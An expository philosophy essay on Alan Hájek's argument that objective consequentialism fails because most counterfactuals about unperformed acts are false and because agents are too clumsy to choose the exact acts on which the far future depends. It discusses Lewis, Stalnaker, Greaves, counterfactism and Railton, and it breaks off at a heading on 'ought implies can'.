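# Hájek's clumsiness problem: false counterfactuals and objective consequentialism

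## Objective consequentialism and the claim that most counterfactuals are false

Objective consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have better consequences, whatever the agent believes. The consequences include remote ones, perhaps until the end of history. Alan Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the view depends on facts about how the whole future would have gone if someone had acted differently, and that most of these facts do not exist. He also raises a second problem, clumsiness, which is that people cannot control their acts finely enough to choose between the exact versions on which the far future depends.

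Hájek, a professor at the Australian National University, presented the argument in an October 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and in a March 2024 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He lectured on it at Harvard in April 2025. The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal or book.

### Acts that nobody performs

Hájek's main example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and going to the pub. Suppose you help her. On the usual wording of consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences, so we must compare the consequences of helping with those of going to the pub. But you did not go to the pub, and an act that never took place has no consequences. Helping her therefore trivially has both the best and the worst consequences, because it is the only one of the two acts that has any.

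The consequences of the trip to the pub are missing, not merely unknown, so more information would not reveal them. Hájek credits an earlier version of this observation to Marcus Singer (1977).

The obvious repair is to define the right act as the one that *would* have the best consequences if the agent performed it. Some consequentialists already do this. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, calls an act right if no alternative to it would have resulted in a greater sum of welfare. Hájek considers this the charitable reading of the theory and directs his argument at it. Evaluating the act you did perform may also require counterfactuals. If its consequences are the things that would not have happened had you acted otherwise, rather than everything that came later, then adding them up requires knowing how an unperformed act would have gone.

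### Counterfactuals and closest worlds

A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". A is the antecedent and C the consequent, and usually A is false. Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" statements. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" suggests that a second assassin was ready to act, and most people would deny it. A false antecedent also isn't enough to make a counterfactual true, though it is enough for the simplest "if" of formal logic. If it were enough, then while I was holding a cup, it would be true that if I let go of it, I would end up on the Moon.

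Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. To assess "if I let go of the cup, it would fall", we consider worlds much like ours in which I let go, allow for the knock-on effects, and check whether the cup falls in all of them. Stalnaker thought that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis disagreed, because he thought several worlds could tie for closest, or there could be no closest world at all. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, for example, they might equally well have been French or Italian. And if a man of ordinary height is over seven feet tall in one world, there is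 another where he exceeds seven feet by less, so there is always a closer world.

Hájek finds the account useful for illustration but rejects it, partly because of what he calls implausible specificity, in which a loose antecedent is paired with a consequent far more exact than it can support. If we change Lewis's "over seven feet" to "at least seven feet", the closest worlds are those in which the man is exactly seven feet tall, to infinitely many decimal places. The account then implies that if he were at least seven feet tall, he would be exactly seven feet tall, which Hájek finds absurd. A follower of Lewis could answer that the height example only illustrated a possible structure and was never a serious measure of similarity. Hájek grants that this may be so, but asks for an example that he is supposed to take seriously.

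### Small acts and future people

The counterfactual about the pub has an enormous consequent, because small acts change who comes to exist. Which child a couple conceives depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and a slight delay is enough to change that. A person walking to the pub holds up a driver, who gets home a little later, and a different child is born the following year. That child grows up, meets people, delays them in turn and has children, and the changes spread until they affect the identity of everyone born later. Derek Parfit discussed the dependence of identity on timing in 1984, and a sizeable literature has followed.

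The value of the future can vary as widely as its population. Hájek imagines one visit to the pub that leads to a line of "latter-day Buddhas and Einsteins" and another, almost identical, that leads to Hitlers and Stalins. He tells readers to be very skeptical of the example. His argument requires only that differences on this scale might follow.

James Lenman had already argued from these facts in 2000 that people are clueless about the consequences of what they do. He claimed that so large a share of those consequences is unknowable that nobody can tell which act would be best in the long run. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replied that this should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world outside the mind. The reply has some force, because a theory of what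 makes acts right can be correct even if nobody can apply it with confidence.

But Dorsey's comparison helps only if there is a truth for people to be ignorant of. Lenman wondered, in a single sentence, whether talk about such vast alternative histories might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts", with nothing for even God to know. Most of Hájek's paper is a defence of that suggestion.

### The thesis that most counterfactuals are false

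Hájek already held a more sweeping view when he turned to consequentialism. His long draft *Most Counterfactuals are False* defends the claim in its title on two grounds. The claim concerns the ordinary counterfactuals people utter every day, and "most" means most of those in an imagined transcript of all the counterfactuals that anyone ever speaks or writes.

One reason to think that most counterfactuals are false is chance. An example is the claim that a fair coin nobody will ever toss would land heads if someone tossed it. Stalnaker told two versions of a story about such claims. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, a thief takes it before they can look, and they quarrel over how it landed. One of them is right, though they will never learn which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they quarrel over how it would have landed. Stalnaker observed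 that we have little inclination here to think that either must be right. Hájek thinks that both are wrong, because if some further fact fixed how the coin would land, the toss would not be a matter of chance.

Even a coin with a 99% chance of heads might land tails, and if quantum mechanics is a guide, the physical world is full of chancy processes like this. If I released a cup, it would very probably fall, but a freak updraught might lift it, or somebody might slide a table underneath. Because it might not fall, Hájek concludes that "if I released the cup, it would fall" is false.

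Hájek's argument relies heavily on the step from "might not" to "not true that it would". Lewis treated the two as equivalent, so that "it would fall" denies "it might not fall". Keith DeRose argues instead that both statements can be true. They seem to clash because a person who flatly asserts that the cup would fall implies that they know it, and "it might not" withdraws that implication. Hájek objects that this account has a stranger consequence than his own view. If every live "might not" rules out knowledge, and speakers should assert only what they know, then people should hardly ever assert the counterfactuals they assert all day.

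The other ground is unspecificity, which applies even if determinism is true and the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything afterwards. Hájek's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is Sophie, who missed a parade at which a baseball player named Pedro danced. The antecedent "if Sophie had gone to the parade" covers many ways of going, and in some of them she gets stuck behind a tall person or goes to the bathroom at the wrong moment. Since she might have gone in one of those ways, Hájek denies that she would have seen Pedro dance if she had gone.

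Hájek defends the inference with a simpler case. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false because Baghdad is not in Italy. It remains false if we add Naples, Venice and Florence to the list. An unspecific antecedent such as "Sophie goes to the parade" works like a very long list of such alternatives, so a single alternative in which the consequent is false makes the counterfactual false.

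### Why a high chance is not enough

In the interview Hájek gives a formula for the truth of counterfactuals. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if

ch(C | A) = 1,

where ch(C | A) is the conditional chance of C given A, taken at a time when A could still have gone either way. Most listeners will want to know why the figure must be 1. A chance of 0.999999 seems good enough for a dropped cup.

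Hájek answers with an argument about a lottery. Suppose any conditional chance above 0.999 makes a counterfactual true. Now take a lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which wins, and suppose the draw never takes place.

1. Given a draw, the chance that ticket 1 loses is 0.999999. So it is true that if the draw took place, ticket 1 would lose.
2. The same reasoning applies to ticket 2, ticket 3 and every other ticket.
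3. If C would be the case given A, and D would be the case given A, then both would be the case given A. Logicians call this rule agglomeration. So if the draw took place, every ticket would lose.
4. By the rules of the lottery, if the draw took place, some ticket would win.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction. We must therefore give up either agglomeration or the idea that a high chance suffices for truth. Hájek keeps agglomeration. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept it, and people rely on it whenever they reason that a cup would fall, that it would break, and hence that it would fall and break.

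The same reasoning applies to the cup, even though a cup is more familiar than a lottery. However small the chance that the cup would not fall, one can describe a lottery in which each ticket has an even smaller chance of winning, and it is still not true of any ticket that it would lose.

Still, the argument doesn't rule out that something besides chance separates the cup from the ticket. Lewis held that a remarkable coincidence, even one that the laws of nature permit, makes a world less similar to ours. A cup floating upwards is remarkable in this way, but a win for ticket 17 is not. Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on what surprises human beings, whereas the laws of physics contain chances but no measure of surprise. He also objects that the theory rules out too much. A hundred heads in a row from a fair coin would be remarkable, so on Lewis's account no run of a hundred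 tosses would ever come up all heads, even if people repeated the experiment so many times that the absence of such a run would itself be astonishing.

Hájek has at times set a higher standard for truth than the formula. In *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, Hájek (2014) points out that a radium atom has zero chance of decaying at any exact instant, though if it decays, it does so at some instant. Given a suitable starting state, the chance that the atom does not decay at a particular instant is 1, but it still might decay then, so he counts "it would not decay then" as false. The later interview omits this refinement, and the lottery argument works without it.

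### False but useful

People use counterfactuals to plan, assign blame and do science, so anyone who holds that nearly all of them are false needs to explain why they work. Hájek says they are loose talk. Calling tennis balls spherical is strictly false, but someone working out how many will fit in a box can treat them as spheres and get a good answer. Similarly, he says, a counterfactual is acceptable for reasoning when the chance of its consequent, given its antecedent, is close to 1.

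Hájek adds a separate condition for when a speaker may properly assert a counterfactual. The chance of the consequent must be 1 given the antecedent and the possibilities that the people in the conversation take seriously. Normally nobody takes seriously the possibility of a table sliding under the cup, so "it would fall" is fine to say. Once somebody raises that possibility, it is no longer fine to say, although on Hájek's view it was false throughout.

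In the interview he describes useful counterfactuals as approximately true, a phrase he had given up some years earlier. The 2014 paper explains the problem with it. A statement that light travels at three hundred million metres per second is approximately true because that figure is close to the actual speed. But a coin with a 99% chance of heads can land tails, and the high chance of heads does not make a world where it lands tails close to one where it lands heads. He preferred to say that there is a duller truth near each useful falsehood, such as "if I released the cup, it would very probably fall". This is the better defence because it explains why the loose statement is safe to rely on without treating a high chance as a degree of truth.

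### Context, high chance and indeterminacy

Most philosophers think that the truth of a counterfactual varies with context. Hájek cites two papers by Karen Lewis for this position and admits that he is nearly alone in rejecting it. On this view, "if I jumped, I would come down" is true in everyday conversation, where speakers ignore freak events. It becomes false when somebody mentions quantum tunnelling, which gives a jumping body a tiny chance of ending up somewhere else.

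Hájek contrasts this with a sentence whose truth clearly depends on context. At the start of a party, the host says that all the beer is in the fridge. Later the conversation turns to all the beer in the world. The host can no longer truthfully repeat the sentence, but can still insist that the first remark was true. Hájek thinks that a person who has just learned about tunnelling cannot insist that the remark about jumping was true, and feels pressure to withdraw it, because the chance of tunnelling already existed when the remark was made. He also complains that nobody has explained how context selects the possibilities that count.

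The comparison is suggestive, but much depends on whether one finds Hájek's arguments convincing. He reports that philosophers of science and metaphysicians tend to, while philosophers of language and mind tend to think he has lost his mind. Whichever group is right, the appeal to context creates a problem for consequentialists, because if what would have happened depends on what is salient in a conversation, then so does whether an act was right.

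In two 2012 papers, Hannes Leitgeb proposed instead that a counterfactual is true when the conditional chance of its consequent is very high. This makes it true that the cup would fall, and it ties truth to something that science recognises. The lottery argument applies directly to this proposal, and Hájek adds a medical case. A doctor tells a patient "if you took this pill, you would survive", and the patient takes it and dies. The doctor said something false, and the family has a much stronger lawsuit than if the doctor had said "you would very probably survive". On Leitgeb's proposal, the first statement could still be true. Leitgeb later worked out a version that preserves agglomeration by making truth depend strongly on context, and Hájek regards it as an improvement in that respect. Theories of this type can therefore survive the lottery argument, but only by dropping agglomeration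 or accepting the difficulties of context-dependence.

Stalnaker's own position is the closest to Hájek's. He holds that there is always one closest world but that, in a case like the untossed coin, nothing settles which world it is. "It would land heads" is then indeterminate, true on some ways of picking the world and false on others. Hájek replies that "it might land tails" is plainly true, and that if it excludes "it would land heads", the latter is plainly false. This reply depends on the link between "would" and "might not" that DeRose disputes. In the paper on consequentialism, however, Hájek does not insist on the reply. Indeterminate statements are not true either, so a consequentialist who accepted indeterminacy would have to say that in almost all cases neither act is determinately better, even when the choice is between donating to Oxfam and going on a killing spree.

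### What the argument about consequentialism requires

The claim that most counterfactuals are false makes the case against consequentialism look more extreme than it is. Hájek notes that most of the paper does not presuppose this claim. He does believe it is false, for example, that the old lady would be happier for the next few minutes if you helped her, since she might fall or take offence. But he concedes that his view of such short-term, unspecific matters conflicts with common sense.

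He needs a narrower claim, which has two parts. First, when an agent does not perform an act, no detailed statement of the long-run history that would have followed it is true. Such a statement may be false or indeterminate. Second, the histories that might have followed differ so much in value that some are better than what actually happened and others are worse. Without the second part, a consequentialist would not need a fact about which history would have followed. If every history that might have followed the trip to the pub were worse than what followed from helping, then helping would be right however the trip would have gone.

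A reader can therefore hold that the dropped cup would have fallen and still accept the argument about the pub. Leitgeb's threshold does not help the consequentialist, because any one detailed future has only a tiny chance of following the visit. Context does not obviously help either, since people in ordinary conversation never treat one sperm among millions as the only serious possibility. A consequentialist who wants to resist the first part of the argument directly has to maintain that one complete future would have followed, even if nobody could ever know which. Several philosophers hold a general view of this kind, which Hájek calls counterfactism.

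## Whether there are facts about what would have happened

Hájek argues in two stages against the idea of one complete alternative future. He first assumes that chance affects what happens after your choice, which he thinks is probably true. He then assumes determinism, because many people expect it to give objective consequentialism its best defence.

### A chancy world

Suppose that you help the old lady and never go to the pub. The argument then has six steps.

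1. If you had gone to the pub, chance events would have followed that never actually take place, such as coin tosses, lotteries and conceptions.
2. When a chance event never takes place, there is no truth about how it would have turned out, at least if none of its possible outcomes has a chance close to 1.
3. The detailed course of later history would have depended on a vast number of these events.
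4. So no detailed description of the history that would have followed is true.
5. Some of the histories that might have followed are better than the actual one, and others are worse.
6. So there is no truth about whether going to the pub would have had better consequences than helping.

Hájek supports step 2 with examples. One is about the first lottery that people would have held after your trip to the pub. He offers "if you had gone to the pub, ticket 17 would have won" as a joke, and the statement is no better with any other number. Conception is like a lottery in which the sperm are the tickets. He adds that he uses the disputed step from "might not" to "not true that it would" because it is quick. He doesn't strictly need it, since ticket 17's small chance of winning is already a reason to reject the statement.

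The chances also shrink fast as events accumulate. If a thousand independent events each have a 99% chance of turning out a certain way, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. The later history of the world contains far more than a thousand chance events, and many are much less predictable than those in this example.

For any act, there is a strongest true statement about what would have happened. It could describe a whole world or contain only what is true in every possible world. Hájek thinks it falls somewhere between these extremes, so it may include a good deal, but not the result of a coin toss.

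The logician Arthur Prior had reached a similar conclusion by 1968, starting from free will. *Can Consequences Be Right-Makers?* (Boulter 2017) quotes a passage in which Prior denies that any of the acts open to a person has "total consequences", because the future also depends on what other free people choose. He wrote that "there is no such totality", not merely that nobody can calculate it.

### A deterministic world

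Under determinism, chance no longer leaves the future open, but the looseness of the antecedent does.

1. "You go to the pub" could come true in countless slightly different ways. You might enter at 6:03 pm, 24 seconds and 17 milliseconds, or one millisecond later.
2. There is no truth about which exact way you would have gone.
3. Small differences between these ways change who is later conceived, and so lead to some histories that are better than the actual one and some that are worse.
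4. So there is no truth about whether going to the pub would have had better consequences than helping.

Your walking speed and the distance to the pub rule out most arrival times, but they don't determine the exact millisecond. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, makes the same point about a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The exact force of the spin determines where the wheel stops. If nobody spins it, Hare says, there is no fact about whether you would have gotten red, because "if you had spun the wheel" does not specify the force. He also argues that two senses of what a person objectively ought to do can differ. One is what an omniscient and rational being with appropriate interests would want the person to do, and the other is what there is most reason to do.

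### A range of histories

A consequentialist may reply that a range of histories is enough for the comparison if all of them are worse than the actual one.

Hájek answers that the range is much too wide for this, since it runs from wonderful histories to horrific ones. His support is thin because it consists mainly of the imagined saints and tyrants. Hilary Greaves gives a better argument in *Cluelessness* (2016). She asks whether an act's unforeseeable effects could overturn a judgment based on its foreseeable ones, and considers two reasons for thinking they could not.

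The effects of an act may not fade with time. If the act changes who is born, its effects include everything those people go on to do, and the number of such people grows from one generation to the next. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that effects do fade, like the ripples that a stone makes in a pond.

The other is that good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves tests this with a random walk, in which each of *n* effects adds or subtracts one unit of value, independently and with equal probability. The total is

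S(n) = Z(1) + Z(2) + … + Z(n), where each Z is +1 or −1.

The expected absolute value of this total grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. It is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. So the effects cancel only partly, and the remainder becomes far larger than the benefit of one old lady's safe crossing. Greaves concludes that the act with the better foreseeable effects has the better total effects in only about half of cases.

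The model is crude, since real effects vary in size and depend on one another. But Hájek doesn't need an even split, only some possible histories on each side of the actual one. The reply about ranges may still succeed in exceptional cases. If an act would immediately have ended all life, for example, there would have been little later history to vary, whereas ordinary choices leave much more.

### Precisely described acts

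Greaves also makes a claim that conflicts directly with Hájek's argument. Assuming determinism, she says that for any "sufficiently precisely described" act, "there is a fact of the matter about which possible world would be realised". She adds in a note that dropping determinism would complicate her discussion without affecting the issues she cares about. Without assuming determinism, Erik Carlson, Johan Gustafsson and Douglas Portmore all define the outcome of an act as the possible world that would be actual if the agent performed it.

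Hájek replies that even a perfect description of your trip, down to the millisecond of your arrival and every movement of your hands, covers only a tiny part of the world. Under determinism, the rest of history follows only from the state of the whole world, so this description isn't enough to determine what would have happened.

Hájek discusses a natural answer on Greaves's behalf in a long footnote. When we imagine you at the pub, we keep everything else as it actually was, except where your going there would have changed it. People often reason this way. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most people will say that if you had taken the bet, the coin would still have landed heads and you would have won.

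The first of Hájek's two rebuttals is that very little is truly independent of what you do. Any bodily movement disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light. Independence, like flatness, is all or nothing, so even a minute influence rules it out.

This rebuttal works against someone who wants to hold later events fixed, such as the result of the toss. It is less effective against Greaves, who can hold fixed the rest of the world at the moment your behaviour first differs. At that moment, your behaviour has not yet affected anything at a distance, and the laws can determine what follows, including any disturbances.

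The second rebuttal is stronger. If determinism is true, the actual past and the actual laws together guarantee that you help the old lady. If you had gone to the pub instead, either a law would have been broken or the past would have been different all the way back to the Big Bang. David Lewis accepted the broken law, and imagined a "small miracle" shortly before your choice. That seems a modest change if laws only summarise regularities, as Lewis believed, but a drastic one if laws govern what happens. Cian Dorr prefers a slightly different past, and Hájek finds this more plausible. On either view, there may be many equally small changes that would have brought you to the pub in exactly the same way. For example, a miracle could affect one neuron or its neighbour. Each change would leave different traces, which would lead to different futures. So even a perfect description of the act does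 not determine which future would have followed.

A third possibility is to deny both that the laws would have been different and that the past would have been different. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) develops a theory of counterfactuals on which both denials are true. This preserves two very natural judgments, but it doesn't help Greaves, because no possible world combines the actual initial conditions, the actual deterministic laws and a different choice. So anyone who accepts both denials must give up the idea that your going to the pub would have realised one particular possible world.

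### What follows for right and wrong

If the counterfactuals are not true, the verdicts of objective consequentialism depend on its wording. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, considers the version on which an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. Tännsjö's definition has this form. If there are no truths about what would happen, it is never true that an alternative would have better consequences, so every act is right. On another version, an act is right if and only if it would have the best consequences. Since no such comparison with the alternatives is true, no act is right.

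In a comment on Pruss's post, Heath White suggested that a consequentialist needs determinate facts only about the relative values of outcomes, but wondered how such facts could exist if the outcomes themselves are not determinate. Pruss shared this doubt.

Treating the counterfactuals as indeterminate avoids both extremes, but it leaves even the choice between Oxfam and the killing spree unsettled.

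Hájek gives an example that doesn't depend on the distant future. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will kill billions of people if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions would die if he connected it, because the coin might land tails. A consequentialist can still count it as bad that connecting the device would certainly expose billions to a risk of death, but exposure to a risk is much less bad than death. A theory that counts only what would certainly happen therefore greatly understates how serious the act is.

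Decision theory has a similar problem. One formula for the value of an option multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that the option would lead to it. Suppose you would lose either $99 or $100 on a bet, but nothing settles which. If "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both certainly false, each has a probability of zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, as if taking it were no worse than refusing.

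### The case for counterfactism

These results give consequentialists a motive to believe that there are facts about what would have happened. Hájek's 2024 paper seems to have no published reply, so the best defence of such facts comes from the wider literature on counterfactuals.

Counterfactism combines two claims. The first is that for any antecedent A, there is an entire world that would have been actual if A had been the case. The second is that statements of this kind are made true by basic facts about what would have been, which nothing else explains. Orri Stefánsson named these facts "counterfacts". The idea goes back to the followers of the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina, who applied it mainly to the free acts of agents. Its modern defenders include Stefánsson, John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss and Moritz Schulz. Hawthorne and Moss take inspiration from Stalnaker, who does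 not accept the second claim.

The view is attractive partly because it can make ordinary counterfactuals true. If there is a fact about exactly what would have happened had I released the cup, then very probably the cup would have fallen. Stefánsson uses this against Hájek's general scepticism. The cup would have had some chance of not falling, but on this view that chance does not show that it would not have fallen, just as a small chance of rain does not show that it will rain.

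Moss has developed another argument, which starts from degrees of belief. Most people, when asked, say they are 50% confident that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if it had been tossed. If Hájek is right that this counterfactual is false, anyone who knows the coin is fair should have no confidence in it. A counterfactist can easily explain the 50% answer, because on that view there is a fact about how the coin would have landed, and the evidence is evenly balanced between heads and tails.

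The argument Hájek singles out in the 2024 paper compares counterfactuals with predictions. Many people think that "this coin will land heads" can be true now, even though the toss is a matter of chance, provided that the coin does land heads. We can picture the possible futures as a branching tree, with a thin red line along the branches that history will follow. Counterfacts are further red lines, each starting from something that did not happen. The grammar also fits, since "would" is the past tense of "will".

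This comparison also challenges step 2 of the argument from chance. If a toss can be chancy even though there is already a truth about how it will land, chance alone does not rule out a truth about how an untossed coin would have landed. Counterfactists can agree that the statement about ticket 17 is absurd, but they say this is because nobody could know it. Similarly, some philosophers believe that an exact number of grains separates a heap from a non-heap, though it would be ridiculous to announce the number.

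### What would make the counterfactuals true

Hájek's main objection is that predictions and counterfactuals differ in what makes them true. We can usually wait and see whether a prediction comes true. Even "a city will never be built here", which no single moment could confirm, is true because of ordinary facts about what people build. No such fact settles how a coin that nobody ever tosses would have landed. The counterfactist must say that "it would have landed heads" is true because of a basic fact that does not depend on what exists or what anything is like. Hájek says he would not know how to begin describing such a fact.

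In his argument against consequentialism, Boulter holds that even an act's actual consequences cannot make it right, because most of them do not yet exist when the agent acts, and a relation requires both of its terms to exist together. But on a popular theory of time, past, present and future events are equally real, so the consequences exist at their own times and can stand in relations to the act. Boulter rejects this theory because he thinks it threatens free choice, though many of its supporters deny that it does. Even if the theory is correct, it does not supply a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, because that landing does not exist at any time.

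Hájek also objects to the number of basic facts the counterfactist needs. There must be one for every antecedent, including "something is different from how it actually is", for which the counterfactist must accept that one particular world would have been actual. The counterfacts could presumably have been different too, so there must be further facts about how they would then have been, and so on without end. This seems to me the weaker objection, since Hájek himself accepts chances conditional on countless acts that nobody performs. His better argument is that science already gives us reason to believe in chances.

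Counterfactists may have a scientific argument of their own. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) examines the Rubin causal model, a method recognised by the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics for estimating the effects of treatments and policies. The model assigns each patient two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and defines the effect of the treatment on that patient as the difference between them. An untreated patient still has an outcome "if treated", which nobody observes. The model thus assumes Conditional Excluded Middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be the case if A were, or C would not be the case if A were. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains, if there is always at least one closest world, this principle amounts to saying that there are never ties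 for closest.

If medicine and economics need the principle, that is a serious reason to accept it. Lin develops this argument, then argues against it by showing how causal inference could work without the principle. Even if it is true, the principle alone is not enough for counterfactism. Stalnaker accepts it but holds that nothing settles which way an untossed coin would have landed. Hájek rejects it and thinks its appeal rests on a confusion. "If someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails" is true, ignoring freak results. It does not follow that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true.

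### Context and moral verdicts

Most philosophers accept that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, which makes counterfactism even more extravagant. There would have to be a separate basic fact for each antecedent in each context in which somebody might use it. Predictions do not depend on context in this way, since nobody thinks that whether it will rain tomorrow depends on what the speakers have in mind.

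If the truth of counterfactuals varies with context, the worry is that moral verdicts based on them would vary too. This worry applies to any consequentialist who relies on counterfactuals, including one who asks only about unspecific or short-term consequences. Two people discussing your evening in different conversations could say opposite things about whether you acted rightly, and both be correct. Hájek doubts that moral judgments depend on context at all. He doubts even more that they depend on it in the same ways as counterfactuals, such as on how precisely people are speaking.

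Neither version of the objection is decisive. A counterfactist can deny that counterfactuals depend on context, and one attraction of the view is that it can make "the cup would fall" true without appealing to context. Other consequentialists can stipulate a single reading of "would" for moral purposes, perhaps one that keeps the past fixed until just before the choice. They would have to explain why that reading is the morally relevant one, but their verdicts would no longer change between conversations. The stipulation would still not settle exactly how you would have gone to the pub. A consequentialist could try to settle that by evaluating only exactly described acts, but people probably cannot choose between acts described so finely.

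## Clumsiness: the limits of an agent's control

Suppose each exact way of going to the pub would lead to one particular future. Entering at 17 milliseconds past a certain second would lead to a wonderful history, and entering a millisecond later would lead to a terrible one. Suppose also that God tells you this. Hájek points out that you still couldn't use the information, because nobody can time a walk through a door to the millisecond.

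Hájek calls an agent clumsy when they cannot carry out an act in one exact way, rather than another almost identical way, just by deciding to. Even a concert pianist is clumsy by this standard. The future might also depend not only on the exact moment you arrive, but on exactly how you move your hands during the next second and on every movement after that. A timed gate might let you in at the right millisecond, but it wouldn't control those later movements.

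Clumsiness is a separate problem from missing facts and missing knowledge. If God told you all the facts about what would follow from each action, that would solve Lenman's problem of cluelessness, in which the facts exist but we cannot know them. It would not help where no fact settles which history would have followed, because God would have nothing to tell you. It would also not solve clumsiness, because you would know which movements to make and still be unable to make them.

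Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, discusses Erik Carlson's example of a man who faces a locked safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. The man lacks only knowledge, since he can dial any ten digits he likes and could open the safe if someone told him the number. But a person who learns the right millisecond to act still lacks the control to act at exactly that millisecond.

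### Options and exact acts

Hájek uses clumsiness to pose a dilemma about what consequentialists should evaluate. He holds that they should evaluate options rather than mere behaviour, where options are things an agent can do by deciding to do them. Consequentialists have little reason to object, because some already build this restriction into the theory. Gustafsson's *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (2019), for example, follows G. E. Moore's 1912 requirement that an alternative lie within the agent's present voluntary control.

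Going to the pub is an option in this sense, but it could happen in countless ways, and Hájek has argued that no single future would have followed from it. Entering at a precise millisecond with precise hand movements might fix a single future, but it is not an option, because you cannot choose it over slightly different ways of entering. So the acts you can choose have no definite long-run consequences, and you cannot choose any acts that do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Hájek for 80,000 Hours, summed this up as "indeterminacy or irrelevancy".

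As we describe an act in more detail, the agent loses the ability to choose it long before the description is precise enough to fix a definite future. Hájek thinks that you can choose the second in which you enter the pub, but not the tenth of a second. Yet even a description to the nearest tenth of a second is too coarse to fix a future. According to *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), a difference of just a few milliseconds is likely to affect which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, and a tenth of a second contains a hundred milliseconds. Logic doesn't guarantee this gap, which depends on how finely people can move and how sensitive conception is to timing, but it seems wide enough for Hájek's purposes.

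Hájek overstates his case when he presents clumsiness as a problem that would remain even if the metaphysics of consequentialism were in good order. Suppose the counterfactists are right, and there is a fact about exactly how you would enter the pub if you decided to go. Then going to the pub has a definite future, however loosely we describe it. God could tell you that things would turn out wonderfully if you decided to go, and you could act on this without controlling your timing to the millisecond. Your clumsiness would only keep you from even better futures that were never among your options.

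The dilemma therefore relies on the earlier argument that a loosely described act does not determine a single future. If agents are clumsy in Hájek's sense, a consequentialist cannot avoid that argument by describing acts more exactly.

### An illustration with a thousand milliseconds

Some invented numbers show how little it helps to know whether a particular millisecond leads to a good history. Suppose you can choose the second in which you enter the pub, but within it you are equally likely to enter at any of its 1,000 milliseconds. If you aim at one particular millisecond, you will hit it about once in 1,000 tries. Suppose also that 500 of the milliseconds lead to good histories and 500 to bad ones. Then your chance of a good history is one half, whether you aim at a good millisecond or pay no attention to the time.

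Getting close to the best act doesn't help either. Crocker (2014), in *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences*, compares this to a lottery. If the winning number is 1-10-13-19-21-28, nobody celebrates having entered 1-10-13-19-21-27. Crocker expects near misses to turn out badly quite often, because small differences in what people do can have very different results.

God could help you more by describing every millisecond instead of two. If good and bad milliseconds are scattered at random, the best of the sixty seconds in a minute will typically contain about 537 good ones. Choosing that second would raise your chance of a good history from 50% to about 54%, which is a large benefit when the whole future is at stake. But the benefit is entirely a better chance. A theory that compares only what *would* happen cannot count it, since you might still enter at a bad millisecond.

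### Vessel's clumsy animals

J.-P. Vessel had already brought human clumsiness into the discussion in *Counterfactuals for Consequentialists* (2003), writing that "humans are, by and large, clumsy animals." In Vessel's example, a powerful demon invites a utilitarian named Sam to flip a fair coin. The consequences will differ radically depending on whether Sam accepts and, if so, how the coin lands. Vessel assumes determinism, but points out that on Lewis's theory there is still no truth about how the coin would land if Sam flipped it. The result depends on the exact flip, as with Hare's wheel of fortune, and Sam cannot make the coin land heads at will.

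Vessel was nevertheless sympathetic to objective consequentialism, and used it as a premise to argue against a rule of logic that Stalnaker and Lewis both held. Under this rule, if A and C are both true, then C would be the case if A were. Hájek also questions the rule, and agrees with what Vessel says about Sam. But he extends the point from the demon's coin to everyday choices such as the one about the pub, and concludes that objective consequentialism is in trouble.

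### Standards and guides

Consequentialists have a familiar answer to the complaint that their theory is useless for making decisions. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, separates the question of what makes an act right from that of how people should decide what to do. Objective consequentialism answers only the first. Someone who accepts it may do better by not calculating at all, for example when an emergency calls for instant action. Calculation can also lead to a regress, in which you must decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend deciding that.

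This answer rebuts part of Hájek's case. He says that what God tells you is not action-guiding in any sense that we should care about, and Railton can reply that a standard of rightness doesn't have to guide action. But Railton's standard applies to the acts "available to the agent", and an arrival at exactly 17 milliseconds past is not available to you. So distinguishing standards from guides doesn't make the theory apply to exact arrivals.

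A consequentialist could drop the restriction and judge any physically possible behaviour. Your arrival at 18 milliseconds past would then be wrong, because arriving one millisecond earlier would have been better. This view is coherent, but it is like calling a roll of the dice wrong. We can regret how the dice fell without thinking that the person should have rolled a different number.

### "Ought" implies "can"

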